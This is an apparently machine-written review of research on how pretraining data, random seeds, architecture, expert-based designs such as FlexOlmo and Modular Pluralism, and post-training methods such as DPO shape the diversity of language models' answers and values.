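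A model trained on more varied text can still learn only the average of its sources. Suppose two communities contribute equal amounts of writing, and on some question 90% of the first and 50% of the second say "yes". A model that can't tell the two apart learns to answer "yes" 70% of the time, which describes neither community. If a label at the start of each document names its source, the model can learn both proportions, and a user can later ask for either one by supplying the label. Labels could therefore prepare a model for steerable pluralism. They need to be accurate, and a label as broad as a country hides the disagreements inside it. The evidence is still thin. Sahu and colleagues report that their cultural tags improved results on cultural benchmarks, but they were studying whether tags preserve cultural knowledge during post-training, so this only indirectly supports labelling a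 pretraining corpus.

### How faithfully models reproduce their corpus

In the ideal case, a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus, as the earlier example of "yes" and "no" answers showed. The same holds for any set of continuations. If *p* is the corpus's distribution of continuations after some stretch of text and *q* is the model's, the average penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ *p* log *q* = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

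The first part is the entropy of the corpus, which the model can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when *q* = *p*. The penalty also discourages overconfidence. When 70% of continuations are "yes", the lowest possible average penalty is 0.61. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 incurs 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 incurs 0.76, although both are off by 0.2.

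Real training falls short of this ideal. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so a model has to estimate *p* from similar passages and may blend rare patterns into common ones. The network also has a limited number of weights, and training is finite. The frequencies depend on context too. A polite request to a chatbot resembles some parts of the web much more than others, and the model's answer reflects the proportions in those parts.

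In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) measured how far models' output falls short of the diversity in their training data. They took 20,000 prefixes of three to five tokens from the training data of three families of open models, and compared the next few tokens in the corpus with those the model generated. Most prefixes have too few continuations in the corpus to measure variety for each prefix separately, so they used a relative of the Vendi score. They subtracted the entropy of the prefixes from the entropy of the prefix-continuation pairs, then took the exponential to get an effective number of continuations per prefix.

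| Model | Training text | Sampling from all tokens | Sampling from the top 90% of probability | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

These numbers grow with the sample size, so they aren't counts of the possible continuations of any one prefix, and they are useful mainly for comparison within a row. The first two columns are the most informative, because sampling from all tokens draws on the model's whole distribution. Even then, the models fell short of their training text by 8 to 12%. The gap also appeared in models with up to 7 billion weights.

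The gap shrank when the model was given a longer prefix. With continuations of 16 tokens, OLMo's shortfall was about 5% after an 8-token prefix and 1.5% after a 32-token one. Part of the gap may therefore come from the test set-up. If a prefix comes from the middle of a document, the model is given four tokens with nothing before them and may treat them as the start of a document. Corpus text also contains typing errors and junk that count as variety but that nobody would miss. Even so, the gap was in the same direction in every test, including tests on image generators. It is also small compared with the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found in finished assistants, though they used a different measure.

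### Values in models with different pretraining

To study how a corpus affects values, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages. They used a version with 13 billion weights and little Chinese in its original training data. They then gave each model standard post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with those of the original model. Training many large models from scratch on different mixes would be the cleanest method, but they considered it prohibitively expensive.

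All three sets made answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect was weaker in other languages, though less so in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. The experiment shows that text alone can shift a model's political answers. It probably overstates the effect the same articles would have if they were scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens, because the model was trained on them last and had seen little other Chinese.

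Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models' answers also tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues repeated these tests on newer models with similar results. This part of their evidence is correlational.

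Language thus works somewhat like a source label, but an unreliable one. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found that multilingual models expressed nearly the same political opinions in several Western languages, and that the small differences didn't match those in opinion surveys. Adding German text to a corpus does not by itself make a model's opinions match those of the German public. The Chinese case may differ because state media repeat the same phrasing on a few subjects and censors remove much of the competing text.

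Ceron and colleagues compared whole corpora with the models trained on them. They gave each model 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in many wordings. On eight policy issues, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data, and the correlation was already strong in the base versions of Olmo 3 and Falcon 2. The corpora agree so closely with each other, though, that Falcon's positions would probably correlate almost as well with Olmo's corpus as with its own. The result is consistent with models learning the politics of the web, but it can't show that a different corpus would have produced different politics.

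Base models from different companies differ in some of their values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When prompted for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models tended to favour words about love and relationships. The researchers also found this difference in the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained both kinds of reward model on identical preference data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already distinguish five kinds of moral concern, and that post-training rearranges these distinctions without creating them.

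Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training method as well as in data, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast between them comes from the data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* has the same problem when it compares models from different parts of the world, because a developer's region affects the training data, the choice of languages and the moderation rules.

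### Favourite metaphors before post-training

Finished assistants overwhelmingly compare time to a river, and many researchers blame post-training for such sameness. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models learn their favourite answers in pretraining. They had found that answers were already very alike after supervised fine-tuning, the first part of post-training, but this didn't show whether fine-tuning had created the favourites or only revealed them.

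The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 950 general examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, and 30 examples that taught it to answer such requests in the form "X is a Y". The 30 examples avoided the five topics under test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images being studied. The researchers then had the model generate 100 metaphors on each topic. Even so, it most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map. Its answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of the answers. With a different sentence pattern ("Like a river, time is ..."), the same images tended to come up, though less often.

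Next, they tried to make the model use particular images by adding a single metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, the share reached only 1% to 12%. In another run, the added metaphors all involved food, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. None of these became common in the model's output, even after about 14 passes through the training examples.

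The researchers then repeated the sandwich metaphor within the training set. The model picked it up from five to seven copies, whereas a plausible image needed only one. They ran this test only for time. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but can't introduce a new one. That conclusion is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from at most seven examples out of almost a thousand. An unusual image evidently does need more examples than a familiar one.

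The failed food metaphors also reduced the average share of the favourite image from 39% to 32%, an effect that gets little attention in the paper. When the researchers repeated the experiment by updating all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on, the photograph's share of nostalgia metaphors fell from 79% to 32%. Other common images may have replaced it, so the answers did not necessarily become more varied, but the favourites seem less fixed than the main result suggests.

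The last set of tests used three base models, Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which had no fine-tuning. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ...", they produced varied completions, including a rubber band and a worm. These outputs were messier and harder for a program to sort, which may exaggerate their variety. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's used a thief. Putting three well-known metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect. When three less conventional metaphors replaced them, the share of Llama's metaphors that used a river fell to 27%, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images.

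A base model can therefore produce both varied and uniform behaviour, depending on the context. This supports the claim that favourites exist before post-training, at least for five metaphor topics and a few fairly small models. Their origin is less clear. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining corpora in detail, and a preliminary check suggested that how often an image appears in the corpus doesn't by itself predict whether it will dominate. Recent corpora also contain chatbots' writing, and Olmo 3's midtraining mix included instructions. "Sure! Happy to help" may simply lead a base model to imitate earlier assistants, in which case some of the sameness began in other models' post-training.

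### Training on model-written text

Chatbot-written text in the corpus becomes a bigger problem when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 answers to a question, and one expresses a rare view. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new answers, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new answers expresses the rare view is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, while a view expressed in half the original answers would almost certainly survive the round. If the rare view disappears, later generations can't recover it from the data.

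Researchers call this loss model collapse. If the loop continues without fresh human text, eventually only one answer remains. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the probability that a particular answer is the one left equals its original share. Starting from 80% rivers, 10% thieves and 10% weavers, the loop would end with only rivers 80% of the time.

Chance alone eliminates common answers slowly. In this simple model, the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, where *n* is the number of answers each generation writes. With 1,000 answers, the probability would take nearly 700 generations to halve. Real models can lose diversity much faster, because they don't reproduce proportions perfectly, and a shortfall like the one Wu and Farnia measured could compound with every generation.

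*Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early phase of collapse, in which rare content disappears, and a late phase, in which the model's output loses most of its variety. The early phase is easy to miss. According to theoretical work that *SynthSentry* (2026) reviews, collapse removes the rare end of the distribution instead of shrinking the whole distribution evenly, so a measure of average quality may hardly change.

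*Context Collapse* reports a proof that the drift stays within bounds if developers add synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and experiments on several kinds of generative model support this. In the example above, the one rare answer would then stay in every later corpus, although its share would fall as synthetic answers were added. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* concludes that repeatedly training on a mix of human and synthetic text is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites later work suggesting that how developers generate the synthetic text also matters.

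*Context Collapse* describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress in generalising. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no such general rule in large-scale training with one round of synthetic text. The right kind of synthetic text, mixed with natural text, made training considerably faster, while text in the style of a textbook made results worse in some domains, especially when the training set was small. These findings are reassuring about a single round but provide little evidence about repeated rounds. The benefits also concern the average prediction penalty, to which rare content contributes little. The paper acknowledges that the range of *n*-grams shrank, but argues that the benefits can outweigh this.

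Changing the training method can delay collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a version of the prediction penalty that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to come from machine-written text. Models trained this way could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. Developers can also try to filter out synthetic documents, but this gets harder as models' writing becomes more like people's.

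## Architecture, random seeds and separately trained parts

Two developers who train on the same corpus can end up with different models if they start from different random numbers or choose different architectures. A developer can also train several parts of a model on separate sections of the corpus and join them afterwards. This gives some control over whose writing shapes which answers, while architecture gives very little and random numbers give none.

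### What a random seed changes

A seed is the number from which a program generates the random values it needs for training, such as the starting weights. Two networks trained the same way except for the seed have different weights and about the same accuracy, but they disagree on some individual cases. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Two equally accurate models can still disagree often. Suppose each answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. They never disagree if they get the same ten wrong, but they disagree on 20 if their errors don't overlap.

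Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this with medical images. They took networks that already recognised everyday photographs, put random values in the last layer, and trained each whole network to classify scans or blood cells. They trained 50 models for each combination of five datasets and four architectures, changing only those random values. Measured accuracy varied by as much as 16% among models with the same dataset and architecture, but statistical tests could rule out chance as the explanation for only two of the 1,000 models.

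Individual images were much less stable. With one architecture, 1.2% of blood-cell images received conflicting classifications from the 50 models, and with another, 50% of breast ultrasounds did. An image counts as conflicting even if only one of the 50 models differs from the rest. For a pair of models, Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model's confidence matches its accuracy, two training runs should disagree at a rate about equal to one model's error rate. The two models in the example would then disagree on about ten questions, so they would share about five of the ten errors each makes. If their errors were independent, they would share only one. A new seed therefore changes some of a model's errors, but leaves far more of them shared than independence would.

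Models also tend to agree more when they are more accurate. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one of the same design, accuracy on breast ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Agreement hardly changed on datasets where the larger network was no more accurate.

The variation that comes from random seeds doesn't reflect anyone's values. If one run produces a model that usually supports compulsory voting and another produces one that usually opposes it, the difference doesn't come from any group's views or from any reasoning. A developer who wanted a model closer to the views of first-time voters couldn't choose a seed to produce one. They could train a hundred models with different seeds and keep the one with the closest answers, but the values would then come from that selection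 rather than from the seeds.

Lockfisch and colleagues call such outcomes arbitrary because a patient's result can depend on a random number rather than anything in the scan. Arbitrary differences can still be useful. If employers use models from different runs, a rejected applicant gets the kind of second chance that *Algorithmic Pluralism* recommends. A hospital can also run several models and send a doctor the scans on which they disagree. This won't catch every mistake, because on some images all 50 models gave the same wrong answer.

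### From the seed to the dataset

An earlier paper, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), compared the effect of the seed with that of larger changes. It studied 82 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard test. It paired ResNet-50, a common network, with models that were increasingly different from it: in seed, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), architecture, training framework and dataset. The training framework is the task from which a network learns. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled photographs, while a contrastive model may learn to match photographs with their captions.

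For each pair, they counted the photographs that only one of the two models classified correctly. They also measured the accuracy of the two models' combined predictions. ResNet-50 alone was right 76.5% of the time. The main comparison used only models that were 74 to 78% accurate, so that differences in ability wouldn't distort it.

| Largest difference from ResNet-50 | Models | Photographs only one model got right | Accuracy of the two combined |
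|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training framework | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

The average rises at each step, from 11.7% for architecture to 12.6% for framework and 18.4% for dataset, but the ranges overlap and two of the rows contain very few models. The steps are also cumulative, and the three models with the largest differences in the last row were all contrastive, so they differed in framework as well as dataset. The fourth was trained on labelled photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, and its 12.5% was no higher than the figures for several models that differed only in architecture. More data of a similar kind seems to do little to vary a model's errors.

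Even the most different pair's errors were far from independent, since some photographs are hard for every model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that one model was right and the other wrong on 23% of the photographs. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would do so on about 36%.

Engineers want models whose errors don't overlap because combining them can raise accuracy more. Adding a second ResNet-50 trained from another seed raised ResNet-50's accuracy by less than a percentage point, while adding ALIGN, a contrastive model slightly less accurate than ResNet-50, raised it by almost seven. This is partly because models specialise. Another contrastive model, CLIP, did better on man-made things and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Each also tended to be more confident in the cases it got right, which helps because the more confident model usually determines the combined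 answer when two disagree. The least accurate version of CLIP was right only 63.3% of the time, but it still raised ResNet-50's accuracy by more than a point. However, the best model in the study was less accurate when combined with ResNet-50 (89.0%) than by itself (90.2%).

Each photograph in this test has one correct label, so the experiment measured variety in errors, not in values. It also used image models at least five years old. The numbers shouldn't be applied to language models, but the weak effect of a new seed and the stronger effect of different training data fit what Li and colleagues later found when they divided a text corpus among several language models.

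### One architecture for nearly everything

The transformer began as a design for translation and has displaced most alternatives in language, vision and speech. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Should attention be all we need?* that this narrows inquiry. Their main concern is path dependency, in which earlier choices make later alternatives harder to pursue. Engineers have built their software around neural networks and learned over years how to make them work. Someone who tries a very different method lacks most of this support, so a disappointing first result may reflect that lack more than the method itself. Finding out would require putting a similar amount of effort into the alternative.

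Researchers may have abandoned convolutional networks, an older design for images, too soon. Transformers overtook them on the main vision tests, but part of the gain came from engineering improvements that work in either design. When researchers added some of these improvements to convolutional networks, they became competitive with transformers on large image datasets.

Another drawback affects scientists who use machine learning as a tool. A result is more believable when several unrelated methods lead to it, even if nobody knows which of them to trust. Philosophers call this triangulation, and scientists can't do it with only one method. Fishman and Hancox-Li also worry that developers using a general-purpose design will be tempted to do without subject experts, who would know which data to use and when an output looks wrong. They add that triangulation helps only if the alternative methods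 work at least tolerably well.

Developers still have good reasons to converge on the same architecture. Image specialists can now borrow techniques from papers on language, which Fishman and Hancox-Li accept is a real benefit. Improving the software for one transformer also helps with others. An unfamiliar architecture is mostly a risk for a company about to spend a large sum on a training run.

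The argument for variety is strong for research, but it gives much less reason to expect a wider range of opinions in models' answers. Pretraining pushes a model of any architecture towards the proportions in its corpus. Architecture matters where models fall short of matching those proportions, because a network's design affects which passages it treats as similar when it generalises. Architecture therefore has some influence over errors. In the ImageNet experiment, the architecture that differed most from ResNet-50 was a transformer.

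Two alternatives to the transformer for text are state-space models, which carry a compressed summary of the preceding text instead of looking back at all of it, and diffusion language models, which fill in and refine a whole passage over several steps. To test whether either answers contested questions differently from a transformer, researchers would have to train both on the same corpus and give them the same post-training. Comparing finished products can't settle this, because products with different architectures usually also differ in data and developer. The same problem affects any attempt to predict shared errors from architecture.

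### Mixtures of experts

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feedforward part, which processes one token at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, several feedforward networks, called experts, take the place of one. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *r*(*x*)*ᵢ* is the router's score for expert *i*, and *Mᵢ*(*x*) is that expert's output, the layer produces

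*y* = Σ softmax(*r*(*x*)*ᵢ*) *Mᵢ*(*x*),

where the sum covers only the selected experts and "softmax" converts scores into positive weights. With two selected experts and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 70% of one output plus 30% of the other. Developers like this design because a model can have a great many weights and use only some of them for each token.

Developers normally train the router and all the experts together on the whole corpus, and the training rewards only better prediction of the next token. The router selects experts again for every token in every layer, so one sentence passes through many combinations of experts. Nothing in this process ties an expert to a viewpoint, so the word "expert" is misleading if it suggests a panel of people with different opinions. A user has no way to request an expert with conservative views.

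### Training experts on separate corpora

A developer can give each expert its own content by dividing the corpus. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) trains a single model on mixed text for a while and then makes several copies of it. Each copy continues training on text from one source, such as court opinions or scientific papers, without exchanging information with the others. The result is a collection of complete language models that branched from a common ancestor in the middle of pretraining.

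One way to use the collection is to combine the experts' predictions:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, expert *j*) × P(expert *j* | text so far).

Each expert's weight comes from Bayes' rule and depends on how well that expert predicted the text so far. Suppose the collection has two experts, one legal and one scientific, with equal starting weights. If the legal expert gave the text so far nine times the probability that the scientific one did, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. If they then give the word "court" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. Most of the weight usually falls on a few experts, so a developer can leave the rest out. A developer can also average the experts' parameters into one model, which takes less compute to run but makes slightly worse predictions.

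Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction penalty, where lower is better. Across 16 kinds of text, a standard model with 1.3 billion weights had a perplexity of 16.3, and a collection of eight experts of that size, trained with the same total computation, had 14.6. The collection had eight times as many weights, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the combination did not do well when each expert was trained on a random portion of the corpus instead of its own kind of text. As with seeds, arbitrary differences between models helped much less than differences in the kind of text they learned from.

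Developers can also remove an expert, which removes all influence of its text as long as that text wasn't in the shared early training. Later work changes how the corpus is divided or how the experts are combined. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) assigns experts to languages. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) puts the experts' feedforward layers into a mixture-of-experts model, averages their other weights, and then fine-tunes the combined model.

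That final joint training is impossible if the owners of the text can't share their text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. Every owner receives the same public model, copies its feedforward parts, and uses the original and the copy as two experts. The owner then freezes the public model and trains only the copy and its entry in the router. Each new expert thus learns to work with the same frozen public expert, which makes it compatible with other owners' experts. The router entry starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents, so mathematical text tends to go to the mathematics expert. A developer can add or remove an owner's contribution by adding or removing one expert and its router entry.

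Shi and colleagues combined a public model with seven experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for separate models combined as in Branch-Train-Merge. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but these averages imply about 24%. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and changed its performance little on unrelated tasks.

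This control over sources could appeal to a community that wants to decide how a model uses its writing. However, Shi and colleagues mostly used tasks that reward correct answers, and did not test whether the experts brought different opinions with them. The design gives some reason to doubt that they would, because its router selects experts by how closely their text resembles the current token. Two communities that argue about the same subject in similar words would have similar router entries, and the model might blend their experts into an average, much as a model without source labels would.

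Merging also limits how different the experts can be. When Shi and colleagues trained experts without the frozen partner, the experts drifted too far apart, and in a smaller test the merged model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. An expert for a community whose writing is unlike the rest of the web may be the hardest to merge, but would also add the most variety. How much training the experts should share before they separate depends on this trade-off between variety and ease of merging.

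### Modular Pluralism

A developer can avoid merging weights by keeping the models separate and passing text between them. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues (2024) attach small "community models" to a large language model. They made six by fine-tuning copies of Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. The large model stays as it is, so the method works even with a commercial model whose weights are secret, provided the company reveals token probabilities.

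The system has a mode for each of the three definitions of pluralism. Its test situations include a proposal to take down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abusive posts.

In Overton mode, every community model writes a comment on the proposal, and the large model combines the comments into one reply. For the 4chan proposal, the comments discussed the benefits of removal, free speech, and how the First Amendment relates to private organisations. One community model also wrote that the plan could backfire by driving users to more hidden places.

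In steerable mode, the user names a value or an identity. The large model picks the comment that best reflects it and uses that comment to write its answer. If the user asks for a judgment of the proposal from the standpoint of free speech, the model might pick a comment about censorship and answer that removal would conflict with free speech.

In distributional mode, the large model calculates the probability of each possible answer once for every comment. It then averages the results, using weights that match the communities' shares of the population:

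*d* = Σ *wᵢ dᵢ*.

Suppose there are only three communities, with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. If their comments lead the large model to support removal with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.49. The result can be wrong even if the shares are correct, because each *dᵢ* is the large model's guess after reading one comment, not a survey of the community.

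Feng and colleagues compared the system with the large model alone and with the large model given a prompt that asked for diverse values or named the relevant perspective. The results below are for the post-trained version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

| Test | Model alone | With a prompt | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant values covered in the reply | 24.7% | 16.7% | 54.9% |
| Correct on whether a value supports, opposes or could go either way | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
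| Matches a US group's most common survey answer | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from countries' survey answers (0 = identical) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The system did best on every test, but by very different margins. It identified a US group's most common answer only about three points more often than the model alone. The coverage figures look better, but they depend heavily on the program that decides whether a reply mentions a value. Coverage under Modular Pluralism was 54.9% with the program used for the table, but 29% with the one used in the main tests. When the large model was the smallest version of Llama 2, coverage fell slightly, from 16.8% to 15.0%. Human judges did find the system's replies more pluralistic than the prompted model's.

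The improvement depends heavily on which communities are chosen. The six default models learned mostly from American and other Western sources, and the improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria. With the base version of Llama 2, the distance from Nigerian survey answers grew from 0.274 to 0.296. When Feng and colleagues added a community model for African culture, the distance from answers in Nigeria and Kenya fell by an average of 6.7%, and results for unrelated communities held steady. The best argument for the modular design is probably that such gaps are easy to fill, whereas retraining a large model to fill one would cost far more.

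The large model still has considerable control over what users read, so a community can have its own model and still not be represented in the answer. The final Overton replies reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and about a third of the sentences in the replies contained nothing from those comments. The replies reflected 57.7% of comments from social media models and 44.7% from news models.

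Running extra models also takes computation. Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models add about 10% to the computation needed for a model with 405 billion weights. They estimate an increase of only 1.7% for steerable mode, assuming that a single community model runs, but the method they describe collects comments from all six before choosing one. The relative increase is much larger for small systems. Six models of 7 billion weights have more than three times as many weights as the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 in their main tests.

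In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) cite this complexity and delay as a reason to train a single model to present many perspectives. Their model has only 3 billion weights, yet its coverage score was 19.1% higher in relative terms than that of a modular system. The comparison favours their method, because they trained the model with rewards for covering perspectives from the same collection that supplied the test. The result still suggests that Overton pluralism needs no separate community models when developers can list the desired perspectives in advance. A modular system still has the advantage that developers can later add a model for a community they left off the list.

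## How post-training narrows answers and values

Pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions of opinion in its corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model the same way on a far smaller set of example answers, which often come from just a few other models. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead train it to produce answers that score well. Both the smaller set of examples and the new goal tend to make a model's answers more alike. Researchers disagree about which matters more, and about how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

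### Why a reward favours the majority

When developers fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])).

The gap between the rewards is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

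Next, the developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective. For one prompt, with *π* for the model in training and *π*₀ for the reference, training maximises

Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets its weight. The pretraining penalty also includes a KL divergence, but that one is averaged over the corpus rather than over the model's own answers. Because of this difference, omitting an answer can add little to the penalty here. A model that stops giving an answer its reference gave 10% of the time can have a divergence as low as −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. In pretraining, the same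 omission would make the penalty infinite.

To find the best possible model, define

*π**(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log *Z* − β KL(*π* ‖ *π**).

Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is zero only when *π* = *π**. The optimum is therefore the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

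Suppose a model starts out giving A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the odds of A become 1.5 to 1, and the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. At that setting, even 51% support among raters would raise A to about 60%. The model matches the raters at β = 1 only because it started out giving both answers equally often. If it had started out giving A only 20% of the time, the trained model would give A 27% of the time with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.1.

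Answers with equal rewards keep their original shares relative to each other, so this objective doesn't reduce variety where raters are indifferent, but they seldom are. If ten metaphors start out equally common and 60% of raters prefer the river metaphor to each of the others, then at β = 0.1 the river metaphor ends up making up about 86% of the answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum. Solving the optimum's formula for the reward gives β log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. When developers put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, the *Z* terms cancel, so they can train on the pairs without a reward model. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum and the model has to generalise from one prompt to another, so the optimum's formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to where it ends.

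### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the diversity of answers from 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 to find out which stage narrows them: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models with different rewards. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. They removed Think's written reasoning and calculated the mean cosine distance between the final answers. The figures below are averages over the tasks, as percentages of the base model's diversity.

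| Line of models | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | Its only stage | 93% |

In SFT, Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct was trained on a similar number of examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data determines the stage of training at which diversity drops. DPO reduced Instruct's diversity more than Think's because Instruct had more left after SFT.

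The Instruct line's SFT, however, started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model, so the −38 in the table is a partial recovery. Think SFT had cut diversity to 38% of the base's level, and Instruct SFT brought it back up to 62%. This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the study, since it means that SFT can add variety as well as remove it. It doesn't show that the number of teachers was responsible, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and included examples of calling software tools, and retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

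Both lines finished with roughly a third of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that data affect how diversity declines but not the level it finally reaches. Two lines that started from the same base model are weak evidence for this. They also used largely the same prompts in DPO and the same reinforcement learning method, and any of these shared factors could explain the similar result.

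The same method can also increase variety in some cases and reduce it in others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the distance between Instruct's answers from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. In Think, reinforcement learning slightly increased variety on most tasks.

The remaining answers often differ in wording but agree in meaning. For story prompts, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different stories among the 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A language model used as a judge chose Think's stories over the base model's 97% of the time. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and other topics from people in many countries, the effective number fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The fall may be larger in normal use, because the recommended temperature for the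 base model is 1.0.

The RL-Zero models behind the 93% figure kept much of their variety because training had changed them so little. They were also much less able, answering 50 to 61% of the school maths problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their stories were no better than the base model's.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning first pushes every answer towards the same conclusion. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school maths and by 32 on geometry, but the variety of the answers hardly changed and did not recover on any task. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the models' weights.

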